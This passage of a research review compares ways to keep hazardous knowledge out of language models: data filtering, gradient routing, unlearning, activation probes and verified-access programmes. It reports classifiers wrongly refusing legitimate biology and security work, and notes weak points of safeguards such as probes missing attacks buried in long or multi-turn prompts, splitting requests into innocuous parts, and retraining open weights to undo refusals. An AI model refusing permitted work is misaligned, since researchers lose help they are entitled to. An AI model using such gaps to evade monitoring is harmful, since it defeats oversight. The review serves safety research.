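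compute ratio = *L*⁻¹(*ℓ*) / *L*⁻¹(*ℓ*₀)

For example, suppose the ordinary model trains for 20,000 steps. If a model without its virology module predicts virology papers only as well as the ordinary model did at step 12,000, its compute ratio for virology is 0.6. A good method keeps the ratio near 1 for everything the developer wants to retain and as low as possible for the rest.

The main experiment used a model of 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each subject made up 0.25% of the training text. GRAM's results were close to those of data filtering on general text, on the subjects it kept and on the subjects it removed. Producing five versions of the model took five training runs with filtering and one with GRAM. An unlearning method applied after training lowered the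 scores on the removed subjects, but a small amount of further training reversed most of its effect. GRAM resisted such further training about as well as filtering did.

At least two quite different training procedures can keep these subjects apart. Besides testing GRAM, Roland and colleagues trained a core on general text alone, froze it, and then trained a small add-on for each subject. This did about as well as GRAM in the main comparison, though it got worse when several add-ons were active together.

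GRAM had a clearer advantage when labels were missing. The researchers hid half of the labels in a test with 400-million-parameter models. Filtering and the add-on method had to treat unlabelled text as general, and both had a compute ratio of 0.85 on the removed subjects, where lower means better removal. GRAM's ratio was 0.60. On general text, its ratio was slightly worse, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. The researchers attribute the difference to absorption but haven't tested that explanation directly in this setting. They also had to make the modules much smaller to get good results, so the same design may not work well both with complete labels and with missing ones.

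### What a filtered model can still predict

A filtered model's compute ratio on the excluded subject measures transfer from neighbouring text, so it is well above zero even when the filtering is perfect. In the experiments with children's stories, filtered models averaged 0.78 on topics they had never seen. GRAM averaged nearly the same on removed topics, 0.77, so there was hardly anything specific to those topics left to remove, although the figure looks poor by itself.

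The filtered model's score is therefore the right standard for judging a removal method, because a much lower score would mean the method had destroyed knowledge that the model could have learned from harmless text.

SGTM may have done some of this on Wikipedia. It left the model worse at predicting biology text than the strict filter did, even though that filter also removed three neighbouring subjects. The reserved parameters may have absorbed biology scattered through articles on other topics, which the filter missed. Alternatively, removing those parameters may have disrupted more general abilities that the model uses to predict biology text. When the researchers trained the model on biology again, its loss initially fell faster than that of a comparable model trained with the weak filter. They take this as a sign that part of the removal was superficial, which favours the second explanation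 for at least some of the gap.

How much a model learns about an excluded subject from neighbouring text also depends on the model's size. Roland and colleagues trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using more text for the larger ones. As the models grew, the compute ratio fell for excluded subjects but stayed high for general text and the retained subject. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size. The researchers suspect that larger models go beyond general language structure and learn more specialised facts, which are harder to pick up from other subjects.

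Rathi and Radford found the same trend with medicine, and Maiwald and colleagues found it with viral proteins. If it continues, small experiments overstate how much two subjects share. But the results for the two largest sizes in the GRAM experiment each come from a single run, and Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses or from a few in a prompt.

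### The price of keeping knowledge apart

The most direct evidence that training affects overlap comes from an experiment with GRAM, which has a setting that controls how often text on a special topic may change the core. Roland and colleagues varied this setting from never to always in the model trained on children's stories, without changing the design or the stories.

| How often special-topic text changes the core | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed |
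|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Always | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 |

Switching off a module removed little knowledge when the core always learned from the special topics, because much of that knowledge was in the core. It removed far more when the core never learned from them. So the topic alone does not determine where a model stores its knowledge of it.

The model with strict separation was worse at everything, including the general stories. Without that separation, the core had evidently been learning something useful from the special topics. Some overlap exists because a model reuses what it has learned, and a developer who prevents that reuse gets a weaker model for the same amount of training.

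SGTM has a similar problem even before its reserved parameters are removed. With the settings that gave the best removal on Wikipedia, the complete model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology. It had never learned biology well, probably because it could store so little of it. When Shilov and colleagues reserved more parameters and loosened the restrictions, the penalty was 30% before removal and 88% after. These settings make the complete model much more useful, but the restricted model keeps more biology than a filtered model would.

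### Subjects that may be inseparable

Roland and colleagues concede that if an unwanted ability overlaps substantially with a wanted one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method. Anthropic concedes the same about filtering and GRAM.

Their experiments don't test the hardest case, which is separating hazardous virology from harmless virology. The researchers labelled text by its source, so every paper in the virology collection trained the virology module, whether it described a dangerous experiment or a routine vaccine study. Switching off the module preserves the model's knowledge of history and chemistry but removes the virology for everyone, including vaccine researchers. To keep the harmless virology, a developer would need labels that distinguish it from the hazardous kind, and the model would have to learn different things from the two kinds of paper. If most of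 what is in the hazardous papers also appears in harmless ones, the core will learn it from those.

The experiments closest to this removed medicine but kept biology, and removed biology but kept medicine and chemistry. Both did some damage to the neighbouring subject, and those subjects are much easier to tell apart than two kinds of virology.

The results for gradient routing were also measured by prediction loss in fairly small models. A model that predicts biology articles poorly probably knows less biology, but loss is an average over every word and doesn't measure whether the model could help someone carry out a task. Shilov and colleagues judged their models too small for WMDP to give meaningful results, and Roland and colleagues also relied on loss, even for their largest model. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on WMDP, but they filtered the training data instead of using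 gradient routing, so their models had no separate store of hazardous knowledge to switch off.

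## The view that the danger lies in the use, so requests should be controlled

Filtering and gradient routing both require someone to decide which texts are dangerous. On another view, much dual-use knowledge can't be sorted that way, because whether an answer is harmful depends on who uses it. If so, removing knowledge from a model can't separate safe uses from dangerous ones, however neatly the model stores that knowledge, and the developer should instead control who gets which answers.

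### The argument from use

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs to know this, but the answer could also help someone with harmful aims. Wybitul places such questions in a grey zone, where the harm depends on who is asking and why. A safeguard that sees only the text has to treat both people alike, so it will either refuse the vaccine designer (an over-refusal) or answer the attacker (an under-refusal). Under-refusals matter even when each answer is innocuous, because an attacker can split a harmful project into ordinary-looking questions.

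Biology has many examples of dangerous knowledge with legitimate uses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom.

A little arithmetic shows why knowing the user helps. Suppose a share *p* of the people who ask a question mean harm, that answering one of them does damage *d*, and that refusing a legitimate user loses a benefit *b*. A developer who can't tell them apart should refuse everyone when:

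*p* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *b*

If one asker in 10,000 means harm and the damage is 100,000 times the benefit of helping a legitimate user, the expected harm of answering is about 10 times the expected benefit. Refusing is better, although it turns away 9,999 legitimate users for every malicious one. If a check on users reduces the malicious share to one in a million among those who pass, the expected harm falls to about a tenth of the expected benefit, and the developer should answer them, even though the question and the model's knowledge are the same.

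Unlearning can't make this distinction because it removes knowledge for every user before anyone makes a request. Refusal training and classifiers can respond to context, but mostly to what users write about themselves, which they can invent. Wybitul therefore proposes refusing grey-zone requests by default and letting users unlock categories of knowledge by proving who they are.

The argument doesn't cover all hazardous knowledge, because some of it has little legitimate use. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to its model Claude Fable 5 into four categories:

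| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), exploit development | Block until better controls can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
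| Benign | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Anthropic blocks the prohibited activities whoever is asking, because they are far more useful to attackers than to defenders. Whether it blocks high-risk dual-use activities, which it describes as part of security professionals' day-to-day work, depends on context. A developer could in principle remove the knowledge specific to the prohibited activities without harming defenders much. The argument that the danger lies in the use is hard to answer for the dual-use activities.

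### Reading misuse from activations

Controlling requests requires a way to recognise the risky ones. One option is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations as it works. The simplest kind gives each token a score:

score = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the model's activations for that token, *w* and *b* are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. The system intervenes when the score passes a threshold. Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their probes cost over 10,000 times less than having a language model judge each request.

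Kramár and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, trained probes to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on other kinds of input. The table compares a simple probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt, an attention probe that learns which tokens to weight most, the probe they selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as the judge.

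| Inputs misclassified (%) | Simple probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, ordinary | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Harmless, about security | 11.4 | 10.1 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Attacks, short | 13.7 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Attacks, in very long prompts | 99.1 | 87.9 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Attacks, over several turns | 63.3 | 35.9 | 26.3 | 13.5 |

The simple probe missed almost every attack in a very long prompt because it averages over the whole prompt, and a 90-token request is only 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt. The selected probe averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest result, which solved most of that problem. It still missed about a quarter of the attacks that unfolded over several turns.

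The second row is the most relevant to adjacent expertise. It covers requests such as explaining a well-known data breach or reviewing code for vulnerabilities, and every detector had far more false alarms there than on ordinary requests. This is partly deliberate, because Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as serious as a missed attack, but a false alarm on a harmless security question as less than half as serious as a missed attack. That is sensible for a service with few security users, though it means those users have their harmless requests flagged more often.

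Probes for biology and chemistry have similar trouble with experts. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) found that existing probes often reacted to a few technical words that appear in both legitimate research and harmful requests. The paper's own probe averages the scores over each run of 16 tokens, then decides from the average of the eight highest-scoring runs, so a single alarming word counts for less. Its training also penalised isolated high scores in harmless conversations.

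The probe improved detection by about 36% over strong earlier probes at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless exchanges. But one of the two main biology tests took its harmless examples from general chatbot conversations, which are much easier to tell from an attack than a virologist's questions. The probe still did worse on long professional conversations full of technical terms, where the activations can resemble those of malicious planning.

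### Reflection AI's cyber probe

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for Beam, a language model made by their company, Reflection AI. The probe keeps a running memory of the conversation, so each score reflects earlier messages as well as the current token. They trained it on more than 50,000 sessions, many of which show a model using software tools on a long task. Another language model divided the sessions into passages and labelled each one harmful or harmless.

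The researchers always labeled purely defensive work, such as developing patches, as harmless and purely offensive work, such as releasing a worm, as harmful. They labeled dual-use techniques, such as network scanning, as harmful only when someone used them for an offensive or malicious purpose.

The researchers set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. On new sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions. Kimi K3, a general language model which classified the same passages from their text, caught 72.7%. The probe had an advantage because it was trained on over a million passages labelled under the same policy, while Kimi K3 was given only the written policy.

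The detection rate also leaves out some of the hardest cases. The labelling model answered a series of questions about each passage and left the passage unlabelled if it was unsure of an answer that would have affected the label. Those passages were excluded from both training and the score. Some of them were presumably in the grey zone, where a reader can't tell the purpose from the text.

On single requests, which differ from the long sessions it was trained on, the probe did less well:

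| Single requests, 5% setting | Harmful requests caught (%) | Harmless security requests flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI's probe | 78.7 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 75.5 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.8 | 2.3 |

The same probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. A harmless security request was therefore about ten times as likely to trigger it as a whole session of ordinary programming.

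### Why a readable signal doesn't mean separate knowledge

These probes show that activations often differ between misuse and legitimate use. A malicious network scan and an authorised one require the same knowledge of network scanning, so a probe that separates them must be detecting something else, such as signs of the user's purpose. Its success therefore doesn't show that the dangerous knowledge has its own place in the model, from which a developer could remove it.

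Suppose one number in a layer represents how to scan a network, and a second represents whether the user seems to have permission. An authorised request produces (5, 1) and a malicious one (5, −1), so a probe that reads only the second number separates them perfectly. Setting the first number to zero would remove the knowledge for both users, while setting the second to zero would destroy the probe's signal but leave the attacker with everything needed for the scan.

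Rathi and Radford's filtered models are a real example of the same gap, since they recognised medical tokens but knew little medicine. A probe's failure is just as hard to interpret. Kramár and colleagues' attention probe missed 87.9% of attacks in very long prompts, but the same kind of probe trained on long prompts missed only 1.3%, so the activations had contained the information that the first probe missed.

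As with counts of shared features, a correlation isn't enough. Researchers would have to disable whatever the probe detects and check whether the model became worse at helping attackers but no worse at helping defenders.

A probe also cannot distinguish legitimate users from attackers who make the same request, and these are the cases that motivate the argument from use. If a vaccine designer and an attacker type the same words into a new conversation, the model computes the same activations for both, so any probe gives both the same score. Telling them apart requires information from outside the conversation.

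### Wrongful refusals in 2026

Fable 5 shows how much a broad classifier can restrict legitimate use. Anthropic released the model in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier fired, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure counts both correct and mistaken alarms on every topic, so it doesn't measure the rate of wrongful refusals. It also gives little idea of what biologists experienced, because Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked.

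In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier and retrained it. In the company's tests, this cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results should have benefited most. Anthropic still sent requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and said that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. Its later help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, repeats that advice for the newer Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and tells users to expect frequent switching in cybersecurity.

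According to the same page, biology was among the categories with the lowest false alarm rates as of September 2026. That rate can be low even if virologists lose access, because Anthropic blocks much dual-use biology on purpose and so doesn't count those blocks as false alarms. A vaccine researcher loses the same help whether or not the block was intended. Any published rate of wrongful refusals therefore depends on what the developer meant to block.

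Even an accurate detector will mostly flag legitimate users if attackers are rare. Suppose one security request in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector performs as Reflection AI's probe did on single requests. Out of 100,000 requests, it would catch 79 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 5,700 harmless ones, so almost 99% of the requests it flagged would be harmless.

Requiring verification for every query about pathogens would disproportionately affect people who work on pathogens, but an average over all users hides this. Wybitul estimates that the requirement would affect only 0.85% of queries to a general chatbot, close to the roughly 0.5% that an earlier Anthropic classifier wrongly refused. An overall MMLU score hides a large loss in virology in the same way.

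Broad blocking also hinders outside testing. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some of their test prompts or sent them to the weaker model.

### Trusted access in practice

Developers now run programmes that relax these restrictions for approved users. In Wybitul's proposal, an identity check costing less than $2 per user would unlock moderate-risk knowledge, and a qualification such as a biosafety certificate would unlock high-risk knowledge. The scheme need not make things worse for legitimate users if developers ask for verification only for requests they would otherwise refuse.

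Anthropic does something similar in security. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had a single level of access until October 2026 and now has three:

| Tier | Who can apply | Work allowed | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | No default limit | Two days |
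| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure | 25 | None |

Applicants verify their identity and describe their work. The higher tiers also require evidence such as professional certifications or past test reports, and Anthropic reviews applications for the highest tier with the US government. Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. In October, reviews for Red Team Access were taking more than two weeks because of high demand. Anthropic also warns approved users that its safeguards may still block some permitted work.

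The delay is short for some people. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes being blocked and getting approval for dual-use security work a few days after applying.

OpenAI runs a security programme called Daybreak, with tiers named Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. It considers an applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers less restricted models to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledges that the standard safeguards cause "high friction for some researchers".

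Verification gives a developer better evidence about a user, but it can't establish what the user intends. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases, made public by Anthropic in September 2026, in which the company blocked scientists whose research with Claude could have supported biological weapons development. A scientific career is evidently not enough to show that a user's requests are safe. Wybitul also warns that linking real identities to requests creates a risk of surveillance, and that requiring certificates unavailable in some countries would exclude legitimate researchers there.

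When a classifier wrongly flags a request, sending it to a weaker model does less harm than refusing it. A student with a harmless question still gets an answer, and if the question is simple, the answer may be just as good. But this method prevents misuse only to the extent that the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability, so the wrongly flagged users who most need the stronger model are harmed most.

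When Anthropic released Fable 5, it also gave a small group of security organisations Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Separate modules like GRAM's could instead control access inside the model by switching on a subject only for users with permission. Wybitul sketches a related design in which a system detects when a module becomes active and then checks the user's credentials. Anyone who avoided the check by keeping the module inactive would also lose the knowledge stored in it, but nobody has yet tested this design.

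### When removal is better, and when refusal is

Removing knowledge from a model takes it away from every user, while refusing requests leaves it available to anyone who gets past the safeguard. Mistakes in refusal are also easier for a developer to correct. Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier within about two months of releasing Fable 5 and didn't need to change what the model knew. A developer who found that unlearning had destroyed useful virology knowledge would have to train it back in or release another version.

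How the knowledge overlaps affects the choice:

- **Little overlap in content or in the model.** If knowledge has few legitimate uses and the model stores it apart from the rest, removal costs other users little and protects against an attacker who gets past every classifier.
- **Overlap mainly in the model.** Two bodies of knowledge may serve different people but share weights because ordinary training mixed them. Unlearning could damage both, so controlling requests is safer for an existing model. For a new one, the developer could keep them apart during training.
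- **Overlap in content.** If attackers and defenders need the same facts, a perfectly precise removal still takes those facts from the defenders. Only a safeguard that considers the user can give them to one group and withhold them from the other.
- **Dangerous conclusions that follow from harmless facts.** Removing the conclusion achieves little if the model can work it out again. A classifier that reads the output has a chance to catch it each time, though it may miss a conclusion that a user assembles from several innocent answers.

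A single subject can contain all four cases, so a developer may reasonably remove a narrow core of knowledge and control requests for the rest. Evidence about features and weights helps to separate the first two cases but can't rule out the third, which depends on what people do with the facts.

### Open weights

This comparison assumes that the developer runs the model and can watch its use. If the developer releases the weights for download, users can run the model on their own computers without a classifier, a probe or an identity check. Reflection AI has published instructions for adding its probe to two common programs for running language models, but someone with a copy of the weights can leave it out. The effect of refusal training remains in the released weights, but it only makes the model less likely to use knowledge it still has, and anyone with a copy can train the model further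 to undo it.

The best protection for an open-weight model is to lack the dangerous knowledge. Wybitul makes the same point about separate models for different users, which resist attack because the unauthorised knowledge is "physically absent". Removal also has to survive further training, so data filtering and other methods that separate knowledge during training are better than most unlearning methods.

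Open release makes the argument for controlling requests harder to apply, but doesn't refute it. A defender may need the same facts as an attacker, and the developer can't choose which of them gets those facts from a released model. It can leave the facts in for everyone, remove them for everyone, or release a model without them and keep the fuller version on its own servers for approved users. Under the last option, a vaccine researcher who can't send confidential data to an outside company has to use the reduced model. How much that researcher loses depends on how far the dangerous knowledge overlaps with legitimate expertise, so the overlap matters far more for an open model than for one the developer hosts.

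## Does shared structure cause the damage that removal does?

Keeping hazardous knowledge separate during training is worthwhile only if removing it does damage because of shared structure. Interpretability researchers, who study what networks compute internally, have long assumed that shared structure causes the damage. According to Wybitul and colleagues, nobody had tested this directly before their 2026 experiment.

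### What earlier studies held fixed

Earlier studies of overlap changed the texts or the unlearning method but kept the model the same.

Most studies that compared texts found more damage on those closer to the forget set. In *PreUnlearn* (2026), damage was smaller for texts further in meaning from the forget set, across two model families and three unlearning methods. *What Should LLMs Forget* measured distance in a model's activations and found the same pattern.

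Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, proved why this should happen in a simple case. They studied linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each feature of an example by a weight and adding up the results. They used gradient ascent to unlearn a single example and compared the outcome with a model retrained without it. The extra error on a retained example is approximately:

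extra error ≈ *c* (*x*_r · *x*_f)²

Here *x*_f is the forgotten example, *x*_r is the retained one, and *c* is the same for every retained example. If all the examples have length 1, error increases nine times as much on a retained example whose cosine similarity to the forgotten example is 0.9 as on one whose similarity is 0.3. Image classifiers behaved similarly. When Dolgova and Stich made a classifier forget the handwritten digit 9, its accuracy fell most on the digits it represented most like a 9.

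But texts that are close together inside a model usually resemble each other in other ways too. Two passages about viruses share vocabulary, facts and style, and any of these might explain the damage. Zhao and colleagues had a related problem with images. Their low-overlap images were also the most unusual, so their comparison did not isolate the effect of overlap. Models tend to memorise unusual images, and Zhao and colleagues found separately that memorised images are harder for most methods to unlearn. This may have hidden part of the effect of overlap.

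Other studies reduced the damage by changing the unlearning method. RA² uses a different target for the activations, and CIR removes common directions from each update. In a small demonstration, Sondej and Yang made a model unlearn the capital of France, using the capital of Italy to find which rows and columns of a weight matrix spread damage to similar facts. Leaving those rows and columns out of the update cut the damage to the model's knowledge of Spain's capital from 33% to 5% of the intended effect. This suggests that the shared part of an update causes the harm, but it doesn't show that a model with less shared structure would be damaged less.

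### Six models with different amounts of separation

Wybitul and colleagues changed the model instead. They trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same 3.7 billion or so tokens of English Wikipedia text. They varied the overlap by using SGTM, the form of gradient routing that steers a subject into reserved parameters, for 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the training steps. They never deleted the reserved parameters. Ordinary training always came first, because mixing it with SGTM steps would have separated biology considerably even in the models with little SGTM.

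The forget set was biology articles, the adjacent set was articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and the environment, and the retain set was all other articles. As the share of SGTM steps rose, biology moved away from the other subjects on all three distance measures (VES, MMD and sliced Wasserstein). Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so the models formed two groups, three with more overlap and three with less.

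The researchers then applied three unlearning methods to every model:

- **Weighted gradient ascent (WGA)** trains the model to predict biology text worse and retained text better. It pushes hardest on the words that the model predicts most confidently.
- **Weight divergence regularisation (WDR)** trains the model on retained text while pushing its weights away from their starting values.
- **RMU** redirects the activations for biology text.

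Running a removal method for longer usually makes the model forget more and does more damage, so a fair comparison requires equal forgetting. The researchers tried four to six settings for each method, with five runs of each, and worked out how much damage came with each level of forgetting. They compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which typically means that the probability a model assigns to the correct next token has fallen by about a third.

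| Method | Damage to retained subjects | Damage to adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| WDR | About 1.3 times lower, error ranges overlap | Slightly lower, error ranges overlap |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear difference |

The table compares the most separated models with the one that had only ordinary training. The texts and methods were the same for all six models, so the differences must come from the models.

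The small effect with WDR may have a simple explanation. Its training loss is:

*L* = loss on retained text − *λ* √( (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*θ*ᵢ − *θ*₀ᵢ)² )

The *θ*ᵢ are the model's *n* weights, the *θ*₀ᵢ are their starting values, and *λ* sets the strength of the push. The formula uses no biology text. The model loses biology because nothing in the training protects it and the method pushes on all the weights, regardless of where biology is stored. Whether dangerous and legitimate knowledge are stored separately might well matter less for this kind of method.

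The adjacent subjects are the hardest to protect, because they are closest to biology and none of the methods used them in training. With WGA, the models fell into the same two groups as before, but with RMU, the results for the six models largely overlapped. The researchers have no firm explanation, but they point out that RMU did so little damage that their experiment may have been unable to detect a difference.

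RMU's fourfold difference in damage to retained subjects also needs some caution, because the amounts were very small, about a hundredth of WDR's. The model with 20% SGTM steps also did about as well as the most separated models, although its measured overlap was higher. Zephyr-7B lost its knowledge of virology when RMU was applied to it, and this experiment doesn't show that more separation would have prevented that loss.

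### What else the training changed

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't change overlap alone, because SGTM may change other properties of a model, such as how concentrated its knowledge is. SGTM steers biology knowledge into a small part of each layer, which may reduce damage by leaving an unlearning method fewer parameters to change. Having fewer shared parameters is a form of reduced overlap, so this explanation supports the general claim that sharing causes damage. But it leaves open whether the distances between activations affect the damage or only change along with the concentration.

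SGTM also trains a model to work without its biology parameters, so damaging them might do less harm, even if the two subjects still shared a lot of structure elsewhere.

The separated models probably also knew less biology to begin with, as Shilov and colleagues' complete model did. Wybitul and colleagues sensibly measured each model's losses relative to its own starting point, but a rise of 0.4 may reflect a different amount of forgotten knowledge in a model that knew less.

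The experiment shows a difference between two groups of models more clearly than it shows a steady trend. The five runs for each setting repeated the unlearning but not the original training, so they can't show how much two models trained the same way would differ by chance. The retained and adjacent subjects, which served as the control pair, also drifted apart. The researchers suspect that SGTM moved unlabelled biology in the adjacent articles along with the labelled biology. If so, the training changed how the model represents medicine and chemistry as well as biology.

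These doubts mostly concern which kind of sharing is responsible and how much damage it causes. Three quite different methods did less damage to retained subjects in the separated models, which would be surprising if sharing had no effect. Shared structure therefore probably causes part of the damage when a developer removes a broad subject from a small model. This is much less certain for hazardous virology in a large model, because the experiment compared ordinary biology with the rest of Wikipedia and measured only how well the models predicted text.

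### Separating first, then unlearning

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, tried to reduce overlap in finished models. They added a loss that pulls a forget text *f* towards a paraphrase of itself, *f*⁺, and pushes it away from a retained text *r*:

*L* = −2*τ* log σ( [*s*(*f*, *f*⁺) − *s*(*f*, *r*)] / *τ* )

Here *s* is the cosine similarity of two texts' average activations, σ converts a number to a value between 0 and 1, and *τ* sets how sharply the loss changes. The loss falls as the forget text becomes more similar to its paraphrase than to the retained text.

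In their most relevant experiment, they first trained Llama-3.2-3B for five epochs (passes through the data), combining this separation loss with ordinary training on retained texts. They then dropped it and ran an unchanged unlearning method for ten epochs. For comparison, they ran the same method for 15 epochs without the first stage. They tested the models on *TOFU*, which uses invented authors, and gave each a score from 0 to 1 that combines forgetting with retained ability.

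| Unlearning method | 10 epochs | 15 epochs | 5 epochs of separation, then 10 of unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.688 | 0.734 | 0.771 |
| NPO | 0.648 | 0.654 | 0.704 |

Separating the texts first helped more than the same amount of extra unlearning. But the first stage had already removed much of the knowledge. A measure of how easily the model completes the answers it is meant to forget fell from 0.890 to 0.434 before any explicit training to forget. The first stage pushes the forget texts' activations away from everything else, which is quite close to what RMU does. The second stage may therefore have done better because much of the knowledge was already gone, rather than because separation made forgetting easier. It is also impossible to tell from the combined score how much of the improvement came from reduced damage.

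Tang and Khanna also used their loss alongside ordinary unlearning on the cybersecurity part of WMDP. It improved the combined score of all five methods they tried on Zephyr-7B, but the best result, 0.674, was about the same as RMU's 0.677. Their evidence is consistent with that of Wybitul and colleagues, but weaker because the effects of the separation and the forgetting are hard to tell apart.

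### When connected facts survive

Shared structure can also affect which of the targeted facts a model forgets. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, whose framework is called SKEB, studied this with Harry Potter and US senators in four models of 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. It measured overlap from the source texts. People and things that appear together in a text are linked, and a question gets a higher score if it mentions names close to the central figures:

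score = Σ (times the question mentions a name) × 0.85^(links to the nearest central figure)

A central figure mentioned once adds 1 to the score, and someone two links away adds about 0.72.

One of the two unlearning methods, WHP, trains the model to give generic answers in place of the real ones. After WHP, the average correlations between score and recall were still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33. The other method, GA+KL, uses gradient ascent on the forget texts while holding other outputs steady, and it made these correlations negative. The researchers suggest that well-connected facts share parameters with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent damages those parameters repeatedly.

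To test whether the link is causal, they rewrote questions to raise or lower their scores without changing what they asked.

| Share of questions answered correctly | After WHP | After GA+KL |
|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring questions, rewritten to score higher | 0.11 → 0.69 | 0.13 → 0.04 |
| High-scoring questions, rewritten to score lower | 0.74 → 0.12 | 0.37 → 0.62 |

All four changes match the signs of the correlations. But among the original questions, the high-scoring ones had better recall than the low-scoring ones even after GA+KL, which is the opposite of what a negative correlation predicts. The rewriting also changed only the questions, so it can't show what would happen in a model that stored the facts differently.

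This study's scores describe connections within the material to be forgotten, not collateral damage. The study is still a reason for caution about the experiment with six models, which found the same direction for all three of its methods. Three methods is a small sample, so a developer using a fourth would need to check whether the direction is the same.

### Does it help to know where knowledge is stored?

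Evidence is mixed on whether changing only the parameters that store the unwanted knowledge avoids any damage from shared structure. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, trained facts about invented authors into a random tenth of the units thought to store facts. They then unlearned those facts by changing either the same units or a different tenth. Across four unlearning methods and two models, changing the units that held the facts gave no significant advantage.

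Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in *LACUNA*, using invented personal data in models of one and seven billion parameters. They scored how well a method's changes matched the weights that stored the data, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SimNPO, the best of three existing methods, scored 0.515. A simple method that was given the location of those weights scored 0.915. In the main test, on email addresses in the smaller model, the simple method removed slightly more of the target data than SimNPO and preserved more of what the model should keep. Its removal also held up better under further training, though not for phone and licence numbers.

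The two studies' results may differ because the knowledge to forget and the knowledge to retain overlapped more in one than in the other. Lee and colleagues had first trained the retained facts into the whole model, so the correct units presumably held as much retained knowledge as any others. Boglioni and colleagues stored information about the people to forget and the people to retain in different weights. Knowing where the target knowledge is stored may help mainly when little else is stored there. But Boglioni and colleagues compared their method with ones that could change far more of the model, not with one restricted to an equally small random set of weights, so some of the benefit may come from limiting how many weights can change.

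The stage of processing that a method changes may matter more than where a fact is stored. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) replaced facts about athletes by changing either the layers that look up a person's sport or the parts that most affect the final answer. They then retrained the models on half of the original facts. About 20% of the other half came back when the lookup layers had been changed, compared with up to 63% when the parts that most affect the answer had been. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) used a score that almost perfectly identified where facts were stored, but the storage location was the better place to intervene for only 17 of 36 facts. Changing a small set of added weights worked better for 35 of them.

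### An experiment on hazardous knowledge

None of these studies separates hazardous virology from the virology that vaccine researchers use. A direct test would apply the design of Wybitul and colleagues to those two subjects. Researchers would train several models on the same texts, vary how much hazardous and harmless virology overlap inside each model, and apply the same unlearning methods to all of them. Once the models had forgotten equal amounts of hazardous virology, researchers would compare them on harmless virology questions that working virologists consider useful.

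Two controls would address the main doubts about the existing experiment. Repeating the original training several times at each level of overlap would show how much models differ by chance. Training other models to keep an unrelated subject, such as music, separate would show whether the training itself makes models more resistant to damage. If unlearning hazardous virology did equally little damage in those models, its overlap with harmless virology would not explain the result.

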